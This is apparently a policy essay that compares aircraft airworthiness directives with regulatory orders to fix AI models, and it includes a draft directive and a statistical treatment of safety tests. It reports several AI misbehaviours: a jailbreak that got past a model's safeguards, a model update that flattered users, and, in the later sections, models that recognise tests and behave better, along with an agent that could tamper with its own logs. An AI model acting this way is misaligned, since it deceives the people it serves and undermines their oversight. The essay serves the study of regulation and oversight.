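| MONITOR Act | A new Commerce Department regulator, with outside verifiers | Refuse approval | The main control comes before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators test; the commerce secretary can block or halt a model | Set standards, block release, halt a model in an emergency, require human oversight | The emergency power appears to cover them |
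| AI Kill Switch Act | The secretary of homeland security | Order a shutdown or a limit on the model | Appears to cover them, subject to the agency's rules |

Blocking a model can lead to a repair, as it did with Fable 5, because the company wants its product back. But a halt is a poor remedy for a moderate danger. If GPT-4o's flattery had continued, a regulator that could only stop the model would have had to choose between cutting off hundreds of millions of people and doing nothing. The SAFE AI Act's standards come closest to a middle option, since a standard could set a maximum rate of harmful answers and leave the repair to the developer. The Kill Switch Act's power to limit a model might also work as an interim remedy, for example by turning off one dangerous feature.

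Daily fines penalize delay, but a repair order should also have a deadline that fits the danger, as an airworthiness directive does. The SAFE AI Act's staggered start dates are a bigger problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would start only after 18 months, which is longer than GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. Until then, the government would have the bluntest power in the bill without most of the standards and testing that should guide its use.

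Companies will also want to know how to appeal an order. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) promises "due process" without explaining what it would involve. Unless Congress provides another route, a company could generally challenge a final order in federal court under the Administrative Procedure Act and ask a judge to suspend it during the case. But a court might be too slow to help. Fable 5 was back online before any judge had ruled on the suit by Anthropic's customer.

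None of these bills is close to becoming law. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the FRONTIER Act as pending in a House committee. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

### The administration's own system

The White House has moved from a voluntary system toward something close to licensing. In early June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a voluntary framework for developers to work with federal agencies on national security assessments. The order explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing before release, according to *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026). Less than two weeks after the signing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export license for Fable 5.

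By mid-September, leading AI companies had also voluntarily committed to giving the government and the public more insight into how they develop models. Like service bulletins, these commitments aren't binding.

In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described the administration's arrangement as a de facto licensing system. The government had not published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. It was also unclear whether companies could still share models with foreign governments. The answer could directly affect safety, because Britain's AI Security Institute was among the testers who quickly got past Fable 5's safeguards.

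Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on advanced AI, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. These audits could produce useful evidence sooner than any of the bills. But an auditor can only report a fault, and somebody else has to decide whether the company must fix it. An unpublished system also can't let everyone with a similar product know what to check, which is one of a directive's main purposes.

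### Who should be in charge

The strongest argument for a dedicated public agency is that companies shouldn't decide how much danger other people must accept. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and other groups made this argument in a September letter to Senate leaders (ARI 2026). They want the government to set binding standards and require independent audits.

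According to *Certified Safe*, an agency would also have a manageable job because few companies can afford to train the most advanced models. Companies that need its approval would have to show it evidence they might otherwise keep private. The paper cites the FAA's record of only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. The FAA is still a good model for AI oversight, but the MD-11 crash in Louisville, the year after the paper was published, makes it a less good one than that figure suggests.

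AEI prefers to start with mandatory transparency, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument against telling developers how to train a model, but a much weaker one against a power to order a result, such as a lower rate of dangerous answers, because such an order doesn't depend on any particular technique. Reports alone may also achieve little, as happened with the airlines' early complaints about the DC-10's cargo door.

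#### An industry body under public supervision

Another option is a private body that the industry pays for and the government supervises. American stockbrokers already have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms, inspects the firms, and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission approves most of FINRA's rules and can overturn its penalties.

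An AI version could pay salaries close to those at the leading laboratories, which a government agency can't easily do. It could update its tests every month without a formal rulemaking and warn every member when one found a new jailbreak. A president would also find it harder to use such a body against a company he disliked. The FRONTIER and MONITOR bills take a smaller step in this direction by relying on outside verifiers.

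The weakness of this idea is that a body for frontier AI would depend on a handful of companies for its budget and much of its expertise, whereas FINRA has thousands of member firms and can lose one without much harm. Outside verifiers have a similar problem if developers choose and pay them, because a strict verifier may lose customers to a lenient one. Before the 2008 financial crisis, credit rating agencies gave top grades to many bad mortgage securities whose issuers were paying for the ratings.

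AI companies are already trying to shape the rules. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, the same week its chief executive, Sam Altman, met congressional leaders. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, which leaked in October. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made it harder to keep a dangerous model off the market. Companies understand the technology and should have a say, but these efforts are a good reason not to give them the final decision.

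#### The risks of a public agency

A public agency could be captured too, as the FAA's dependence on Boeing shows, and it is easier to misuse for political ends. All three main bills would put the new regulator in the Commerce Department, which issued the Fable 5 order. Congress could reduce the risk of political misuse by requiring the agency to publish its evidence within days, test competing models for the same fault, and let emergency orders expire unless it renews them. These requirements would barely hinder an agency responding to a real danger.

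Expertise may be harder to get. *Certified Safe* treats hiring enough skilled staff as an open question, and even the FAA was short of experts in its own risk method. The SAFE AI Act would place evaluators inside companies, where they should learn quickly, but they may also come to share the assumptions of the engineers they work beside every day.

The agency would also need to catch cheating. Volkswagen installed software in 11 million vehicles that reduced emissions only during laboratory tests, and misled regulators until an employee told them the truth in 2015. *Certified Safe* describes a similar trick, in which a company has the regulator test one model and releases another, as one of the hardest problems to solve. Test results might also mislead the agency without any cheating by the company, if a model detects that it is being tested and behaves better.

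The power to order a fix should probably belong to a public agency, even if private verifiers do most of the routine testing. The agency would need enough technical staff to repeat the important tests, and the right to run them on the model that customers use.

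## What carries over from aircraft to AI models, and what does not

An agency with the power to order fixes to AI models could copy much of the airworthiness directive, including the finding of danger, the deadline and the right to propose a different fix. It would have more trouble deciding which models share a fault and proving that a fix worked, because an inspector cannot tell from a part number how a model will behave.

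### The cases compared

The table leaves out the European Commission's new power and the American bills, since neither has yet produced an order to fix a model.

| Case | Who found the fault | Binding order? | What changed | Check on the fix | Did the fault return? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DC-10, 1972: a cargo door blew off in flight | Airlines complained; the NTSB investigated the accident | No | Wiring and a support plate, on most airplanes | Factory records, false for one airplane | Yes, near Paris in 1974 |
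| 737 MAX, 2018: one bad sensor forced the nose down | Boeing and the FAA, after a crash | Yes | The flight manual | A guess that 99 in 100 crews would cope | Yes, in Ethiopia in 2019 |
| 737 MAX, 2020: the same fault | As above | Yes | Software, wiring, manual and training | Simulator and flight tests, then a flight by each airplane | No known case |
| MD-11, 2025: an engine came off | A repair shop saw a cracked part in 2007; the FAA acted after the crash | Yes | Bearings and inspection schedule | FAA approval of Boeing's procedure, then inspections | No known case |
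| A320, 2025: the nose dropped in cruise | Airbus, after one incident | Yes | Software, back to an earlier version | Part numbers read from each computer | No known case |
| Tesla Autopilot, 2023: drivers stopped paying attention | NHTSA | A recall that Tesla agreed to file | Warnings and limits on use | NHTSA's tests and crash data, after release | Disputed |
| Waymo, 2025: taxis passed stopped school buses | Waymo's monitoring and school bus cameras | A recall, filed after the fix | Driving software | Waymo's own validation | Violations continued, perhaps from another cause |
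| Claude Fable 5, 2026: a jailbreak got past safeguards | Amazon researchers | Yes, but it required a license and not a fix | A safety classifier | Tests by Anthropic and CAISI | Not reported |
| GPT-4o, 2025: an update flattered users | OpenAI's staff, after release | No | The whole model, back to an earlier version | Experience with the earlier version | Partly, since that version also flattered |
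| Stable Diffusion 1.5, 2023: training data linked to abuse images | A Stanford researcher | No | The dataset, but not the model | Hashes of the linked images | Unrepaired copies remain in use |

How well a fix is checked seems to matter at least as much as whether the order was binding. Faults came back after people relied on the factory's paperwork for the DC-10 and on a guess about pilots for the 737 MAX. Waymo's violations continued after the company had validated its own update. These few cases can't prove a rule, and some of the fixes are too recent to judge.

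A binding order matters most when a company would rather not act. OpenAI withdrew an embarrassing update without being ordered to, but McDonnell Douglas lobbied for a voluntary program and was slow to carry out the work.

### Finding an unsafe condition

The FAA can find a product unsafe before anyone knows the cause, as it did with the MD-11. This carries over well, because developers often can't explain why a model misbehaves.

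How dangerous a jailbreak is depends partly on what it unlocks and partly on what other models can do. Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it reaches only requests that the company blocks as a precaution, narrow harmful if it unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and universal if it unlocks a whole class of them. A regulator could reasonably demand action on a universal jailbreak within hours and leave a minor one to the company. The regulator should also review its findings every few months, since the danger may shrink as other models catch up or grow as people connect the model to new tools.

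### What counts as the same model

The FAA must also find that other products of the same type design are likely to have the same fault. For AI models, this requirement covers three quite different situations.

**Identical copies** of a model are easy to recognize because their weights have the same hash. But the weights alone don't determine how a copy behaves. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, but only Fable 5 has the strong safeguards. A regulator should therefore define a model's "type design" to include the system prompt, classifiers and tools around it. EASA similarly limited its A320 order to certain combinations of software and airplane.

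Fine-tuned descendants of a faulty model have different hashes from the original and may or may not have its fault. Aviation's rule for modified aircraft is a good model for handling them. Under section 39.17 of eCFR's *Airworthiness Directives*, an owner whose modification interferes with the ordered work must either show that the modification removed the danger or propose another way to address it. A corrective directive for AI models could presume that every descendant has the fault until its operator shows otherwise. That seems fair, because testing a model for one known fault takes fairly little work. The presumption should also cover models trained to imitate the faulty model's answers, even if they share none of its weights.

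**Unrelated models** can share a weakness. According to Anthropic, other companies' models could write the same exploit as Fable 5, but a finding about one model's design wouldn't cover the others. In its July 2026 directive on the A320, EASA invites reports of similar failures in parts that the directive doesn't cover. An AI regulator could go further by sending its test for a new fault to every large developer and giving them a week to return the results. It would then order fixes only from companies whose models failed.

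### An order to block and an order to retrain

A directive for an airplane can specify an action exactly, down to the part number. Among orders for AI models, an order to block a behavior comes closest to this precision. A regulator can require a company's model to refuse at least 99 percent of the requests in one test set and no more than 2 percent of the harmless requests in another. The regulator and the company can both run those tests the same afternoon.

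An order to retrain an AI model is harder to write than an order to repair an aircraft. If a regulator orders a developer to train the model on 10,000 safe answers, the developer knows exactly what to do, but the model may still give dangerous advice afterward. The regulator could instead require training until the model stops giving dangerous advice, but nobody knows in advance how much training that will take or how to tell whether the behavior is gone.

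An order to block a behavior can fail, and so can an order to retrain the model. People can reword a request until it gets past a block, and a block can stop harmless requests too. Soon after Fable 5's release, a writer for Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and the safeguards switched him to a weaker model (*Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*). Retraining can hide a behavior without removing it, or disrupt other behaviors. It is still the better order for a fault like flattery, which occurs throughout ordinary answers, because a classifier would have to block a large share of normal conversation.

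For both aircraft and AI models, the regulator should order a result and leave the method to the company. The FAA already does something similar in its A320 directive, where it makes steps labeled "required for compliance" mandatory. Operators may do the other steps differently, using accepted methods, without asking permission. An AI regulator could require certain test results and only recommend training methods.

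### Deadlines, alternatives and return to service

Deadlines carry over, but they should often be much shorter for AI models. A chatbot with ten million conversations a day will have another 70 million in a week, so a regulator should usually require an interim remedy within hours. But retraining takes weeks, and a company that rushes it may create a new fault.

Alternative methods of compliance fit AI even better than aircraft, because the developer knows far more than the regulator about what might work. The main risk is that a company tailors its alternative fix to the regulator's test. The regulator should therefore keep some test questions secret and replace them after each use.

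Regulators need to publish the criteria for returning a suspended model to service. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Fable 5 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), but the department never said what Anthropic had to show. Aviation also has a useful intermediate stage. Under section 39.23, the FAA can let an owner fly an unrepaired airplane to a repair shop, with extra restrictions. A regulator could similarly let a company run a suspended model in closed tests or for a short list of trusted users.

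### A draft corrective directive

Suppose that a company called Marlow runs a chatbot called Marlow 4, and that in long conversations it sometimes recommends too much medicine for a child. The company, the model and all the numbers are invented. A directive could read:

1. **Effective date.** This directive binds each operator on receipt. The agency will publish it within two days.
2. **Models covered.** It covers every version of Marlow 4 whose hash appears in the annex, and every model fine-tuned from one of them.
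3. **Unsafe condition.** In conversations of more than 20 messages, Marlow 4 sometimes recommends an unsafe dose of medicine for a child. It did so in 40 of the agency's 2,000 test conversations. A child could die. The agency does not yet know the cause.
4. **Interim action.** Within 24 hours, each operator must block at least 99 percent of the answers in test set A that give a child's dose, or return to Marlow 3 if that model passes the test in clause 5.
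5. **Permanent action.** Within 60 days, Marlow must supply a model that recommends no unsafe dose in 6,000 new test conversations, which the agency will choose.
6. **Limits on side effects.** The repaired model may refuse no more than 2 percent of the harmless medical questions in test set B. It may not do worse than Marlow 4 on the safety tests in the annex, beyond the margins stated there.
7. **Evidence.** Marlow must let the agency test the model that customers use, and must keep a working copy of the faulty version for two years.
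8. **Alternative methods.** Any operator may propose a different fix or deadline, and may use it once the agency agrees in writing that it is acceptably safe.
9. **Missed deadline.** If an operator has no approved fix after 60 days, it must stop the model from answering any question about medicines. It may still run the model in closed tests.
10. **Return to service.** An operator may first offer the repaired model to 1 percent of its users for a week. If unsafe doses stay below 0.05 percent of long conversations about children's medicines, the agency will end the interim action within two working days.
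11. **No reinstallation.** Nobody may put a version listed in the annex back into service.

Clause 3 describes the dangerous result rather than a supposed cause, so Marlow can't comply by fixing the wrong thing. Clause 9 ends the interim remedy even if the permanent one is late, which the FAA's 2018 order on the 737 MAX did not do. Clause 11 copies EASA's ban on reinstalling the suspect A320 software.

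The agency can check clause 4 on the first day. Clause 5 is weaker, because passing it is evidence only about conversations like the ones the agency tested.

### What a clean test proves

The figure of 6,000 tests in clause 5 comes from the rule that *n* clean, independent tests limit the failure rate *p* to about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. To see where the 3 comes from, set the chance of a clean run to 5 percent:

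(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

For 6,000 tests, that is 0.05 percent, so even if no test produces an unsafe dose, there could still be up to 500 in every million such conversations. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to doctors who read that an operation has had no complications so far.

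Requiring a perfect score can also be unfair to the company. If the repaired model's true failure rate were 0.01 percent, one-fifth of the limit, it would still have about a 45 percent chance of failing at least one of 6,000 tests. The agency could instead allow up to three failures in about 15,500 tests. That would give the same confidence that the failure rate is below 0.05 percent, and the same model would pass about 93 percent of the time.

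Showing that a fix improved a model can take more tests than showing that the model's failure rate is below a given limit. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that 299 tests without a failure are enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 percent. Reliably detecting that a fix has halved a 1 percent rate takes about 3,700 tests of each version.

#### Tests that are not independent

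These figures assume independent tests, but many test sets contain the same question in slightly different words. Kaur gives an example in which each question has 25 versions whose results are mildly correlated (0.1 on a scale where 1 means identical). In that case, Marlow's 6,000 tests would be equivalent to fewer than 1,800 independent ones, or about 29 percent.

A model can also answer the same question safely many times and then give a dangerous answer. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) tested models three times on each question at their least random setting. All of them scored well, but the scores didn't show how reliable the models would be in sustained use.

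Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a partial solution. They estimated how likely each question was to produce a bad answer, even if it hadn't yet, and measured how the highest probability grew as they added questions. They used 900 questions to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, and 86 percent of their forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten. These forecasts are rough, but a regulator would learn much more from them than from a count of zero failures.

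### Attackers who adapt

A block that works 99 percent of the time sounds strong. But if somebody makes 100 independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

To keep that chance below 5 percent, the company would have to block about 99.95 percent of attempts. A regulator would need about 6,000 blocked attempts in a row to be confident of that rate.

One successful bypass isn't necessarily a disaster. Anthropic says that when the Amazon technique gets past Fable 5's new classifier, the answer isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. A host can also spot and close an account that repeatedly triggers the block.

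Real attackers learn from each refusal and can reuse and share wording that works, so their attempts aren't independent. A model that blocks 99.95 percent of the attacks in a fixed test set may still fail almost every time against one particular prompt.

Testers can imitate such attackers, but they must count their results differently. If an expert makes 100 attempts and bases each one on the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial. It can still be strong evidence if it separates safe models from unsafe ones. Suppose the expert breaks into 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptably safe ones. A failed campaign then cuts the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of nine:

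(1 − 0.9) ÷ (1 − 0.1) = 1/9

If the expert also breaks into 85 percent of the acceptably safe models, a failed campaign cuts the odds by only a third. The regulator therefore has to know how well an attack works on a model with the fault. It can find out by running the attack on the faulty version, which is a good reason for clause 7.

Metal fatigue is much easier to test for. A crack grows according to the load and the number of flights, and inspecting it doesn't change how it grows or make it disappear. Engineers can put a test structure through thousands of simulated flights and apply the results to airplanes in service. They can still misjudge fatigue, as they did with the MD-11 part that cracked after 6,058 flights.

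### Models that recognize a test

A model's bad behavior might disappear when an inspector arrives. Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Differential*, define a measure of this:

evaluation differential = rate in test-like conditions − rate in conditions like real use

In one example, a differential of −20 percentage points means that a model that schemes in 5 percent of tests does so 25 percent of the time in real use. An average score provably can't reveal this difference, however many tests go into it, so the 3/*n* rule fails even with a bigger test set.

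The evidence that models notice tests is fairly strong. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite work by Anthropic that found internal signs of test recognition in about 26 percent of the problems in a programming benchmark, but in under 1 percent of real conversations. Reading a model's reasoning may not reveal that it has recognized a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute asked two Claude models after a task whether they had been in a test. Opus 4.6 recognized tests 45.5 percent of the time, up from 12.5 percent for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested without prompting 2.3 percent of the time, down from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5.

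It is less clear how much suspecting a test changes what models do. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. The open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24 percent of hazardous tasks when its reasoning showed it suspected a test, and in 39 percent otherwise. The other two open-weight models also acted unsafely less often when they suspected a test. But *SayDo* found no systematic effect on outcomes, and in one case a model suspected a test and still carried out the dangerous instruction.

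Some suspicion may also be harmless to the measurement. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) points out that an unusual, high-stakes task can make a model suspicious in real use as well as in a test, so the results still represent real use. Suspicion is a problem when it comes from artificial surroundings, such as fake files or an odd computer setup. The clause 10 trial with 1 percent of users avoids this because the conversations are real.

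### When a repaired model needs new approval

If a future law required approval before release, a regulator would have to decide whether a retrained model was still the approved one. For aircraft, section 21.93 of eCFR's *Changes to Type Certificates* defines a minor change as one with no appreciable effect on weight, strength, reliability or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. A company can get a minor change approved before it sends the FAA any supporting data. For a major change, it must supply the data and show that the change and every area it affects meet the rules.

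A product needs a new type certificate when a change to it is so large that the FAA would have to repeat a substantially complete investigation of the product, according to eCFR's *Changes requiring a new type certificate*.

Taken literally, that test would make almost every fine-tuned model a new product, because a developer can't show in advance which behaviors fine-tuning will leave unchanged. But requiring complete approval for every safety fix would discourage companies from fixing safety problems.

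A workable compromise would be to repeat all the automated tests after every change and reserve human review for larger ones:

- A new classifier or system prompt would count as minor if the tests showed no appreciable effect outside the behavior it was meant to change.
- Fine-tuning would count as major by default, because its effects can appear anywhere.
- A model trained from scratch would need new approval, even if the company kept the old name.
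- A return to an approved version would need no new approval, but the company would have to check that it still worked with the current tools and instructions.

The company shouldn't make the final decision on whether a change is major or minor. In aviation, the certificate holder classifies its own changes, according to guidance from the FAA. Boeing made MCAS about four times as powerful without redoing its failure analysis. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle, so it would probably have classified the change as minor.

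Small changes also add up. Twenty updates that each raise a model's failure rate by 0.05 percentage points raise it by one point in total, though a test of any single update would probably miss the difference. Section 21.101 requires the FAA to consider a change together with earlier relevant ones when deciding whether it is significant, and FAA guidance covers these cumulative effects (FAA, 2022). An AI regulator should compare each update with both the previous version and the last version that people reviewed in full.

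Under the same section, a change is also automatically significant if the assumptions behind the original approval no longer hold. A company might get a chatbot approved on the assumption that it only answers questions, then let it run programs and send email. That should trigger a new review even if the model's weights haven't changed.

### Where AI models are easier to fix

A fix can reach a hosted model faster than an airplane because the company that runs the model can update every copy at once, without waiting for thousands of owners. ch-aviation's *Airlines scramble to fix A320 flight controls issue* reports that the A320 software change took a few hours at most and fitted between flights. Even so, the change needed a mechanic at each airplane. OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o reached every user in about a day.

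The host can also keep a complete log of what the model did. Airlines told the FAA about only four of the ten MD-11 bearing failures that investigators later found. Marlow could search its logs for every conversation about children's medicines, count the unsafe doses and warn the parents who received them. Privacy promises to customers may limit this. An AI agent with enough access might also tamper with its own records, so it should not have access to the logs.

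Marlow could use those logs to test a fix before release, by giving the repaired model the same conversations that led the old one to recommend unsafe doses and checking its answers. It could then run both versions side by side, with the interim block protecting users of each, and compare how often the block is triggered. The FAA could never have compared crash rates for the old and new 737 MAX software by flying both with passengers aboard.
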